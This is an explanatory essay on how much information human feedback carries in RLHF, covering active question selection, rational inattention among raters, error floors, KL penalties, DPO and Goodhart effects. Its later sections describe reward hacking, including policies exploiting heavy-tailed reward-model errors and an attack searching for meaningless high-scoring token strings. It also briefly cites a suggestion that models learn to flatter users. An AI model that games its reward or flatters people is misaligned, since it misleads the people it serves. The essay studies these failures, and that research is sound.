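where Ψ̄ is the average ratio. With four trains that are equally likely to be the best and rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most 2, so the expected regret over 100 journeys is at most 16.7 points.

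The bound depends on the entropy of the best action, H(A\*), rather than the entropy of the reward function, H(R). The reward function determines the best action, so H(A\*) cannot exceed H(R) and is often much smaller. In the shop example, H(A\*) is zero, although the customer's preferences among 1,000 products may take thousands of bits to describe.

### Choosing which chatbot answers to compare

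RLHF can require hundreds of thousands of human judgements, so developers of language models have reason to choose questions carefully. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind researchers, describes a method that needs far fewer judgements.

The program starts with a language model of 9 billion parameters, which writes 16 answers to each prompt. These can form 120 pairs. A reward model with 100 small add-on networks, called heads, estimates the probability that a person would prefer one answer in a pair to the other. The heads start from different random settings, so they disagree most where the data so far leave the preference uncertain. The program sends the rater the pair for which the heads' estimates have the highest variance.

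Variance is a cheap substitute for information gain. When the heads disagree only slightly around an average probability m, the gain is approximately

I ≈ variance / (2m(1 − m)) nats

The variance is zero when every head predicts 50%, so the method would not ask the platform question. But variance and information gain can rank questions differently. If half the heads predict 45% and half predict 55%, the variance is the same as if they predict 1% and 11%, but the answer in the second case gives about five times as much information.

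For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The developers could learn something about which answer is right only from a choice between the second pair.

Asghari and colleagues compared their method with standard RLHF, which collects all the judgements on the original model's answers before any training starts. They measured how often raters would prefer the trained model's answers to the original's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 judgements, their method matched standard RLHF with 200,000. The choice of pairs explains only part of this tenfold gain. The method also updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 judgements, and makes a small adjustment that stops performance from collapsing during this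 kind of training. A version with these changes but randomly chosen pairs also did much better than standard RLHF, although not as well as the full method.

The paper also projects a thousandfold gain, with 1 million judgements matching 1 billion under standard RLHF. This is an extrapolation from a curve fitted to the results. The experiments used no more than about 200,000 judgements, so the projection extends the standard RLHF curve to about 5,000 times that number.

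The experiments used simulated raters. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, scored both answers, and the program drew the rater's choice from the Bradley–Terry model. The learner also assumes Bradley–Terry, so its assumption about how raters make mistakes was exactly right. Asghari and colleagues point out that the simulator is much larger than the model being trained, so its preferences are more complex than the learner can easily represent. That makes the test harder, but it does not introduce systematic mistakes, such as a preference for confident answers that are wrong. The same simulator also judged the final models, so a flaw in its preferences would not have shown up in the results.

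### Questions the assistant never thinks to ask

An assistant calculates expected information gain from its own beliefs, so it can misjudge how useful a question will be when those beliefs are wrong. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) notes that choosing questions this way can be less effective when the assumed model doesn't match people's real preferences.

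The designers' four theories omit the traveller's need for step-free stations. If the assistant offered two itineraries that differed only in step-free access, all four theories would predict that the traveller was equally likely to pick either. The question therefore has an expected gain of zero, and the assistant never asks it. An assistant that asked questions at random might eventually ask it. The answers would not change its beliefs about the four theories, but if the traveller picked the step-free itinerary 20 times out of 20, a designer who looked at the record would realise that something was missing.

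A similar problem arises when the assistant has the right theories but is too sure of one of them. Suppose it is 99% sure that the traveller cares about price and not scenery. Asking the traveller to choose between cheap and scenic had an expected gain of 0.53 bits when the two theories were equally likely. Now the expected gain is only 0.02 bits, so the assistant will probably ask about something else, even if it is wrong.

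Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, address this second problem for robots that learn first from demonstrations and then from questions. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee might keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot may then wrongly conclude that the person does not mind the cup passing close to people. An existing method can detect which features the demonstrator neglected, and a language model can estimate which ones are irrelevant to the task. Merker and colleagues use both to revise the robot's beliefs before it asks anything. They keep what it learned about the features the person handled carefully, erase what it learned about the neglected ones, and set the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. Questions about the neglected features then have the highest information gain,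 because the robot is most uncertain about those features.

In simulations of a robot arm carrying objects over a table, rewriting the beliefs improved rewards over the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%. Another version kept the original beliefs but chose the questions that conveyed the most information about the neglected features. It learned more slowly than the version with rewritten beliefs, which suggests that asking about the right features is not enough if the robot starts out confidently wrong about them.

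Merker and colleagues also tried telling people what the robot was unsure about, because people's answers give little information about features they aren't paying attention to. They tested both ideas on 12 people, who each tried all four combinations of original or rewritten beliefs, with or without an explanation. After ten questions per task, both changes had significantly improved the learned reward, and their combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects. Participants also found the questions easier to answer with explanations but did not significantly prefer having them, and one said they liked balancing the features themselves.

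The researchers told participants which objectives to pursue and gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test the effect of an incorrect list. In the simulations, mistakes in the list made the robot start with a worse reward, because it discarded information it should have kept. When only one feature was neglected, explanations helped at first, but after more questions the learned reward got worse. The simulated person now considered only that feature, so their answers no longer showed how to weigh it against the others.

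## Human feedback as a channel of limited capacity

However well an assistant chooses its questions, an answer can convey only what the person notices and manages to express. Suppose the traveller compares two tickets with the same price and times, but one becomes worthless if the first train runs late. The traveller would care a great deal about this rule, but it is on page nine of the conditions, so they see no difference and pick at random. After enough such answers, an assistant that assumes the same β for every question will conclude that the traveller doesn't mind the ticket becoming worthless.

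Some researchers treat a person giving feedback as a channel, whose input is what the person wants and whose output is their answer, and study how much information gets through.

### From wants to answers

Cao describes a chain from a person's wants to their judgement to the signal they give. The link with the lower capacity limits how much information about the wants can reach the signal. Both links operate in a context that everyone can see, such as the user's question to a chatbot.

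The format of an answer limits how much information the signal can carry about a person's judgement. A choice between two options conveys at most 1 bit, and a score from 1 to 10 at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026), which studies how one language model can teach another, calculates that a comment of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 150,000 could carry about 17,600 bits. This calculation treats every string of tokens, including gibberish, as equally likely. If the traveller has one of 1,024 possible objectives, even the longest comment conveys at most 10 bits about which one it is.

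A comment box also does not help a traveller give feedback on page nine if they have not read it. Once people can express themselves freely, their judgement usually limits the information in their feedback more than the feedback format does.

### The cost of paying attention

The traveller could have read page nine but had reason not to. Economists study this trade-off in the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims proposed in 2003. The theory assumes that people can find out almost anything about their options but that taking it in requires effort, so they choose what to attend to. According to *Rational Inattention*, a review by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), Sims set a fixed limit on the information a person can process, while most later work assumes that each unit takes effort to process.

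Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out what a price on information implies for choices among separate options. Let v be the values of the options, which the person does not know exactly, and let P(i|v) be the probability of choosing option i when the values are v. The person picks these probabilities to maximise

E[vᵢ] − λ I(v;i)

where I(v;i) is the mutual information between the true values and the choice, and λ is the price of a nat. Someone who always chose the same option would pay nothing, because their choice would not depend on the values.

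The solution follows from the penalty identity. For any fixed distribution q over the options, the average KL divergence of P(·|v) from q is at least I(v;i), and the two are equal when q gives the person's overall frequency of choosing each option. The person's problem is therefore the same as choosing P and q together to maximise the average value minus λ times the average divergence. For a given q, the best probabilities are

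P(i|v) = qᵢ exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σ qⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ)

This is the softmax rule with β = 1/λ, weighted by a default tendency q. Habit supplies a similar weight in Ortega and Braun's theory, but here the person's beliefs and the penalty λ on information determine q. The best q maximises the average of λ ln Σ qⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ) over the values that the person thinks possible.

Suppose the scenic route is worth one point more than the express on clear days and one point less on foggy days, 40% of days are clear, and λ = 1. The best default is to take the scenic route 28% of the time. The traveller checks the weather just carefully enough to take it on 52% of clear days and 13% of foggy ones. Their choice provides 0.13 bits of information about the weather, out of the 0.97 bits needed to know it for certain. The default lowers the log odds of the scenic route (the logarithm of the odds in its favour) by 0.93 whatever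 the weather. An assistant that ignored the default would infer that the scenic route is worth only 0.07 points more than the express on clear days, instead of 1.

If fewer than 27% of days are clear, checking the weather is not worth the effort and the traveller always takes the express. Their choices then contain no information about how much they enjoy the view on a clear day. Suppose 25% of days are clear and the railway opens a third route, worth five points more than the express in fog and five points less in clear weather. Checking becomes worthwhile, and the traveller takes the scenic route on 99% of clear days, although they never took it before.

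Matějka and McKay point out that no random utility model allows a new option to make an old one more popular. They also show that people ignore duplicates they know to be equally good. Ten paraphrases of one chatbot answer would therefore compete with a distinct answer as a single option, whereas the ordinary softmax rule would count each paraphrase separately.

The default disappears when the options look interchangeable before the person examines them, because every qᵢ is then the same and choices follow the plain softmax rule. Developers can make this more likely by showing two chatbot answers in random order. But length and formatting are visible at a glance, and a rater who expects longer answers to be better will lean towards the longer one before reading either.

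The softmax form also depends on using mutual information to measure the cost of attention. Matějka and McKay justify this by supposing that each yes-or-no question has a fixed cost, since the average number of well-chosen questions is close to the entropy they remove. Other cost functions lead to other choice rules. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for given prior beliefs, a suitable cost function can produce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model, including one with normal noise.

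Maćkowiak and colleagues regard mutual information as a useful benchmark. They expect it to fit best when people make the same kind of decision repeatedly and can get information in whatever form they like. It fits perception poorly, because telling 49 balls from 51 by eye is much harder than telling 10 from 90, even though the uncertainty to remove is the same if only those two numbers are possible in each case.

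A rater who compares thousands of chatbot answers may learn which features are worth checking, but may miss a new kind of error by checking only those features.

### Close differences and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies this idea to reward models. Let Δ be the difference in value between two options, as the person would judge it after examining everything relevant. The log odds of choosing the first option are

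ℓ = η + βΔ

where η is a default tendency and β depends on the comparison, because some differences are easier to see than others. Xing presents this as a simplified model motivated by rational inattention, which implies it exactly only in a special case. Horter and colleagues list earlier methods that let β vary with the type of feedback or the rater's expertise, but a rater's β can also change from one comparison to the next.

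Suppose the traveller compares two tickets whose values differ by only 0.1 points, and the difference is easy to see, so β = 1. The ticket with the rule on page nine is 5 points worse than its rival, but β for that comparison is only 0.02. In both cases βΔ = 0.1, and the traveller picks the better ticket 52.5% of the time. A standard reward model assigns a gap of 0.1 to both pairs. More answers to the same questions would not help, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product βΔ.

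Xing proves that if η is also unknown and can differ between pairs, any set of rewards fits the data. If there are no default tendencies, the rewards must agree with the majority on each pair, so the votes show which option is better but not by how much.

A reward model can still get the order wrong. In Xing's example, three options A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, there are no default tendencies, and the majority is right about every pair. For instance, B and C could be tickets from the same company, which are easy to compare, while A comes from a company with unfamiliar conditions. The table shows what happens when developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to unlimited answers, spread equally over the three pairs:

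| Comparison | Difference in value | β | Share choosing the better option | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A or C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B or C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B above A although most people prefer A. This happens because the fit has to reproduce each option's total number of wins. Out of 100 answers to each question, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 times and B wins 40 + 88 = 128 times. B gets its extra wins against C, because people find those two easy to compare. If the developers had not compared A with C, the model would fit the remaining answers perfectly and rank A first.

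In Xing's test, some reward function can fit the data exactly if and only if the log odds around every loop of comparisons add up to zero. In the example, they are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A. These add up to 2, so no reward function fits exactly. If β were the same for every pair, the sum would be β(1 + 1 − 2) = 0.

### Information grows with the square of attention

When β is small and there is no default tendency, the probability of choosing the first option is about ½ + βΔ/4. The KL divergence between two nearly fair coins is about twice the squared difference between their probabilities, so the average information in an answer is

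I(Δ;Y) ≈ β² Var(Δ)/8 nats

Halving β therefore cuts the information to a quarter. If Δ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, an answer conveys 0.16 bits when β = 1 and 0.0018 bits when β = 0.1, about 90 times less. An assistant that goes with the majority answer needs 11 answers to find the better option with 95% reliability when β = 1, and about 1,100 when β = 0.1. Xing derives lower bounds for any method, which are 4 answers when β = 1 and 325 when β = 0.1.

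Hidden differences may also be rare. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers a learner that must distinguish two reward functions that differ only in a small fraction of situations. Answers about other situations do not help. If one comparison in a hundred involved the relevant difference and β was 0.1, developers would need about 110,000 randomly chosen comparisons. They could find the relevant comparisons sooner by choosing their questions well, but Xing notes that this cannot make up for people's inattention.

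Xing therefore proposes a standard for methods that help people judge work too complex to check unaided, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a judge. Such a method is useful to the extent that it raises β on the comparisons that matter.

### Chatbot votes and tilted bars

Xing looked for inconsistent loops in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. No set of model scores could account for 4.2% of the weighted sum of squares of the log odds. Votes simulated from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, in which any inconsistency is sampling noise, averaged 2.5%. Only 0.8% of these simulations were as inconsistent as the real votes.

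The inconsistency is real by this test, but small. The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits per vote, of which Xing estimates about 0.0013 bits remain after allowing for sampling noise. The best fit to the three tickets loses 0.060 bits per answer, more than 40 times that remainder. Inconsistency as small as the Arena's would mostly affect the order of nearly tied models.

The votes also don't show that attention is the cause. They pool many people and prompts, and combining groups that are each consistent can produce inconsistent totals, as Xing acknowledges. The result was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each model (p = 0.06) and no longer significant when the sample also included sparsely compared pairs.

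Xing's other study used data from an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known for every choice. The equivalent of β ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive participant to 2.70 for the most sensitive.

A single choice conveyed 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time conveyed 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. An extra second looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as one extra step of difference between the bars. Xing cautions that people may look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

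Xing recommends that companies collecting human feedback release response times. These might help to distinguish close differences from hidden ones, but the experiment does not test this directly. The bars were fully visible, so a slow answer usually meant that the two were close. A traveller who never reaches page nine may answer as quickly as someone with an easy choice. Quick answers that split evenly might then be a sign of a hidden difference. As Xing notes, the task also involved perception rather than preference.

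### A floor on the error rate

Cao turns a limit on the information in feedback into a minimum error. Suppose a person has one of M targets, all equally likely, and each target has its own best response. A response that suits a different target incurs a loss of at least L, on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner sees the person's feedback, which conveys at most C about the target, and chooses a response. By the simpler form of Fano's inequality, the learner picks the wrong target with probability at least 1 − (C + ln 2)/ln M, so

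expected loss ≥ L × [1 − (C + ln 2)/ln M]

If there are 1,024 possible targets and the feedback conveys 3 bits, the error rate is at least 1 − (3 + 1)/10 = 60%. Reducing the error rate to 10% would require at least 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 bits. With a million targets, the same error rate would require at least about 17 bits.

Whether a learner can reach this floor depends on how the person conveys the 3 bits. If the person names the right target 40% of the time and otherwise names a wrong one at random, they convey about 3 bits and the learner's error rate is 60%. A person who presses one of eight buttons without mistakes also conveys 3 bits, but the learner can then give at most eight different responses, so it is wrong about at least 1,016 of the 1,024 targets, or 99.2%.

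A high error rate does not always mean a high loss. Suppose the target is a person's ranking of six options, and the loss is the share of the 15 pairs that the learner puts in the wrong order. There are 720 rankings, so 3 bits of feedback leave an error rate of at least 58%. But two rankings may differ in only one pair, so the smallest loss from a wrong ranking, L, is 1/15, and the lower bound on the expected loss is only about 4%.

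The formula also assumes that the context gives no information about the target. A user's request to a chatbot usually conveys a lot about what they want before they rate anything, so M should count only the possibilities that the request leaves open.

Cao pairs this lower bound with an upper bound on error from PAC–Bayes learning theory and argues that capacity controls both. The upper bound is the error on the training data plus a term for how strongly the learned model depends on that data. If we replace this dependence with Cao's upper bound on it, the extra term is at least √(C/2), where C is the capacity in nats, however many labels there are. At a capacity of 3 bits (2.08 nats), the term exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so this version of the bound on error is uninformative.

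### When more answers help

The floor does not depend on the number of labels, and Cao concludes that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound". This follows from the model's assumption that each label concerns a new target, drawn independently of the others, and that the learner responds to each target after seeing only the feedback about it.

The assumption fits some situations, such as when a million strangers each give a chatbot one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the chatbot receives at most 1 bit from any of them. But people's wants overlap, so feedback from some users can help the chatbot serve others. If earlier feedback showed that nearly everyone has one of 16 targets, 3 bits from a new user would lower the floor to 1 − (3 + 1)/4 = 0.

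A traveller who uses the same assistant for years can answer many questions about the same objective, and if that objective stays fixed, n answers can convey up to nC bits. At 3 bits per answer, three answers reduce the lower bound on the error probability for 1,024 targets to zero. A person with eight buttons could narrow 1,024 targets to two in three answers, if the assistant changes what the buttons mean each time, and could identify the target with a fourth. A person who names the right target 40% of the time has a 95% chance of naming it at least twice in ten answers, while wrong targets rarely come up twice.

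Xing also uses Fano's inequality, but adds up the information over labels:

error rate ≥ 1 − (Σ dₜ + ln 2)/ln M

Here dₜ is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the answers that any two candidate reward functions predict for question t. When β is small, dₜ is proportional to β², so how much each extra answer helps depends on attention. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate reward functions, and the options in each question differ in value by at most one point. Reducing the error rate to 10% then takes at least 12 answers when β = 1 and 1,110 when β = 0.1. Replacing dₜ with the capacity of an answer tightens this lower bound to 50 answers when β = 1 and about 4,400 when β = 0.1.

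These calculations assume that people's mistakes are independent. If the traveller skips page nine every time, no number of answers will reveal what they think of the rule, and Cao's conclusion is right.

Cao's paper is purely theoretical and leaves measuring people's capacity to future work. It suggests that limited capacity helps explain why language models flatter users or score well without doing what people wanted. On this account, once a model has learned everything the feedback conveys about people's wants, further training fits quirks of the feedback. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it against other explanations.

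### Whether people have a capacity

The error bounds use capacity only as an upper limit, so they also apply to people if the model of their answers is right. But reaching capacity requires the kind of redundant code that people don't use when they answer questions.

In principle, the assistant could supply the code by giving each of 1,024 objectives its own sequence of correct answers and choosing questions to match. The traveller would then only have to answer the questions. But they would have to divide the objectives in whatever way the code requires. One question might ask the traveller to choose between an itinerary that suits 512 unrelated objectives and one that suits the other 512. Few people could tell which itinerary suited them better, so β would fall, which would reduce the capacity.

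A channel's capacity is also supposed to be fixed, as Sims's limit on information is. If information instead carries a penalty of λ per nat, the person decides how much to take in, and Matějka and McKay show that they take in more when the stakes are higher. The traveller might ignore page nine for a ticket that costs 10 euros and study it for one that costs 500.

The capacity of human feedback is also difficult to measure. Xing could calculate that a choice between two bars conveyed 0.33 bits because the experimenters had set the angles. Nobody can set what a person wants in the same way, so any estimate of capacity depends on an assumed model of how wants lead to answers, and that model may be wrong.

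Information theory also requires a list of possible inputs, and the designers' list of four objectives omits step-free stations. If the traveller asks for step-free stations in a comment box, the message may convey zero bits about the listed objectives, but it is still very useful because it identifies an objective the designers missed.

In *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, Nixon (2026) tries to derive such a list from the agents. Rate–distortion theory studies how many bits a description needs for a given accuracy. Here, two agents observe the same events, but one has more memory and so can distinguish more histories. In one small simulated environment, that agent could distinguish 781 kinds of history and the other only 289. A simple count suggests that the agent with more memory must send about log₂(781/289) ≈ 1.4 bits per step to convey its intentions,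 and in the simulation the receiver's errors fell sharply near that rate.

The idea behind the limit is sound. If three situations look the same to the receiver and the sender has only two messages, the receiver must confuse at least two of the situations. But Nixon's theorem states that the average loss is at least the full loss from the least harmful such confusion, even though a confusion that arises once in a thousand steps should add only about a thousandth of its loss to the average.

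The result also mainly concerns how well an AI system can explain itself to an overseer, rather than how well it can learn what people want. Nixon treats the AI as the sender and the human, who has less memory, as the receiver. Nixon extends the result to RLHF, where information about what people want flows from the human to the AI, but describes the implications as qualitative. To calculate an actual limit, researchers would have to estimate how many distinctions a person and a language model can make, which remains an open problem.

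## Information penalties when the learned reward may be wrong

A reward function learned from any kind of human feedback will contain errors, and a machine that maximises it tends to exploit them. Suppose the booking assistant scores 1,000 itineraries. Their true values to the traveller are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point, and each score adds an independent error with the same distribution. The scores are right on average, but the top-scoring itinerary has an average score of 4.6 and an average true value of only 2.3, because itineraries with large positive errors are more likely to come first.

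That itinerary is still much better than a random one. The harm is greater when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose ten of the itineraries are of a kind that nobody compared during training, and their errors are ten times as large. One of those ten gets the highest score about 98% of the time, and the average true value of the top-scoring itinerary falls to about 0.2. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When further training raises the learned reward but lowers the true one, researchers call the result over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

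An assistant that knew how unreliable each score was could correct for it. Using Bayes' rule, it would halve the ordinary scores, divide the ten unreliable ones by 101, and again choose an itinerary worth about 2.3. But a standard reward model gives each response a single score, with no measure of how reliable that score is, so developers usually limit how far training can move a chatbot from the model they started with.

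### Staying close to the starting model

Let π₀ be the starting model, which gives response y to a prompt with probability π₀(y), and let R̂ be the learned reward. In KL-penalised RLHF, developers look for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) R̂(y) − λ D(π‖π₀)

By the penalty identity, the best policy is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R̂(y)/λ) / Z

Suppose the starting model gives response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time, and that the learned rewards are 0 for A and 2 for B. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 for B, so the best policy gives A 55% of the time and B 45%. Its average reward is 0.90 and its penalty is 0.41. Always giving B would raise the reward to 2 but also raise the penalty to ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

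In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used this formula to train a language model without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts by solving the formula for the reward:

R̂(y) = λ ln[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + λ ln Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 gives the probability that a person prefers y to y′:

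P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] − ln[π(y′)/π₀(y′)])))

Developers then adjust π directly to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. In the example, the logarithms are 1.51 for B and −0.49 for A. The gap of 2 corresponds to a prediction that people prefer B 88% of the time. If they do, DPO with λ = 1 gives the same 55% for A and 45% for B.

DPO's penalty restrains the policy less when data are scarce. If the data contain a single comparison between A and B, and the rater chose B, the likelihood keeps rising as B's probability grows relative to A's. This happens for every value of λ, so training pushes the probability of A towards zero unless something else stops it.

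### A Bayesian reading

The formula for π\* has the form of Bayes' rule, as Tomasz Korbak and colleagues pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). The starting model is the prior, and exp(R̂(y)/λ) is proportional to the likelihood of some evidence, such as the response being good. The starting odds of B against A are 1 to 9 and the evidence favours B by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, so the updated odds are 0.82 to 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that λ sets the strength of the evidence, so a strong penalty gives a modest update.

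On this reading, training approximates an updated model. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes two easily confused divergences. The penalty is the divergence from π₀, but maximising the whole objective is equivalent to minimising the divergence from π\*.

The updated distribution is over responses, not reward functions, and the update treats the reward model's scores as correct. Suppose B's learned reward of 2 is an error and its true reward is −2. Updating on the true reward would have lowered B's share to 1.5%, but the policy gives it 45%. The penalty keeps B's share below 100%, but the average true reward still falls from −0.2 to −0.9.

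The penalty therefore keeps the trained model close to the starting model, which helps people only if the starting model is good or the reward is least reliable far from it. The second condition is plausible because raters usually compare responses from the starting model or a similar one. But if A is a common misconception and B is the correct answer, the same penalty keeps the probability of the misconception at 55%.

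KL divergence also doesn't depend on the consequences of a change in behaviour. If the assistant begins every message with "Good morning", which the starting model does 5% of the time, the change is harmless but the divergence is ln 20 ≈ 3 nats. If the assistant instead books a train from the wrong city once in 100 messages, and the starting model does so once in a million, the divergence is only 0.08 nats.

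### Rare responses with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty can make up for errors in the reward. The paper writes the learned reward of a response as U = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the error. Whether the penalty can make up for the error depends on how often the starting model's responses have extreme errors.

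Suppose first that V and X are independent and normal with variance 1. The factor exp(U/λ) then shifts the mean of each by 1/λ, and the divergence K from the starting model is 1/λ². The true value therefore rises by √K. When K is 4 nats, the learned reward has risen by 4 points and the true value by 2. Half the gain in learned reward is false, but more optimisation always raises the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value grows without limit as λ falls to zero.

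A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In that case, a policy can earn a huge learned reward while barely departing from the starting model. To construct one, choose a high threshold t and let F(t) be the probability that the starting model's response scores above it. Raise this probability to c/t by scaling up all the responses above t by the same factor, and scale down the rest slightly. The average score rises by roughly c or more, because a share c/t of responses now scores above t. The divergence is approximately

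(c/t) ln[(c/t)/F(t)]

The table shows the exact divergence in nats for c = 10, with one heavy-tailed distribution and two light-tailed ones:

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | F(t) = 1/t³ (heavy) | F(t) = exp(−t) (light) | Normal (light) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10 | 50,000 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain in learned reward stays at 10 or more, and a larger c would make the gain as large as desired. Almost all responses stay the same. If the true values are light-tailed, such a small divergence cannot raise their average by much, so almost none of the gain in learned reward is a gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They show that the construction also works for a model that writes one token at a time, because such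 a model can reproduce any distribution over complete responses.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that catastrophic Goodhart is more likely if developers cap the divergence or keep adjusting λ to hold it near a target. Under a fixed cap, a policy can raise its score by making rare hacks more extreme and offset the added divergence by giving up real quality.

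They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using one built on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. For 30,000 random strings of tokens, Pythia's scores also looked approximately normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its probability under Llama was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would need a divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would raise the average score by only 0.02.

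### Light tails are not enough

These measurements are hard to reconcile with a 2023 finding by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that the true reward in RLHF first rises and then falls as the divergence grows. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true reward should never fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true value.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error X averages zero at every true value V. V is normal with variance 1, and X is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If we accept only responses that score above a very high threshold, nearly all of them have V between −1 and 1 and a large positive error. As the threshold rises, their average true value tends to 1, not to zero as the paper states, because responses with V near 1 need slightly smaller errors to pass. The paper's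 point still holds, since the average true value would grow without limit if the error were independent of it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also proved that the tail of the error is decisive. They distinguished a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. They found that dependence did not change the nature of the effect when both were light-tailed, but they gave a heavy-tailed example in which over-optimisation occurs. Kwa and colleagues' example seems to conflict with the light-tailed result, unless a ceiling on the true value does not count as a change in the nature of the effect.

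A different penalty can deal with heavy tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = ln(Σ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α)) / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, but for larger α it penalises large increases in probability much more heavily. For the heavy tail in the table, the divergence of order 2 is 11.5 nats at t = 1,000 and 13.8 nats at t = 10,000, so the penalty grows as hacks become more extreme instead of shrinking.

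Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot against a small reward model and used a stronger reward model to judge true quality. To make the tails heavy, they raised each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. Under a KL penalty, the judge's score rose and then collapsed while the learned reward kept rising. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the judge's score typically rose and then levelled off. But the penalty weight was 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so part of the improvement may come from a stricter penalty.

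They had to create the heavy tails in that experiment, but not in another that used TOMPA, a 2026 attack that searches for meaningless token sequences with abnormally high scores. With a KL penalty, the score from the attacked model kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues had warned that their search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and this result suggests that a reward model with well-behaved scores on ordinary text can still have extreme errors elsewhere.

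### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that the true reward grows with the square root of the divergence before it falls, as in the normal example. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, they also found that an explicit KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given divergence but not the true reward. A penalty may therefore have little advantage over stopping training early.

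*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a bound with one term that grows with the square root of the divergence and another that is subtracted to account for errors in the reward. An intermediate amount of optimisation is therefore best, and the right amount should depend on how much feedback the developers have.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out that dependence for a simple model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. A policy chosen using M comparisons, with a divergence of at most K, can then beat the starting model by at most

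σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

For any s > 0, a standard inequality bounds the gain by K/s + sσ²/2, and minimising over s gives the limit from K, σ√(2K). The other limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest. The policy can at most choose the best of about 2pM relevant responses among those compared, and the maximum of many normal variables grows very slowly with their number.

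If p is 1%, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2σ, and 3 million allow 4.7σ. The useful divergence is about 8.7 nats in the first case and 11 in the second. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in proportion to ln(pM).

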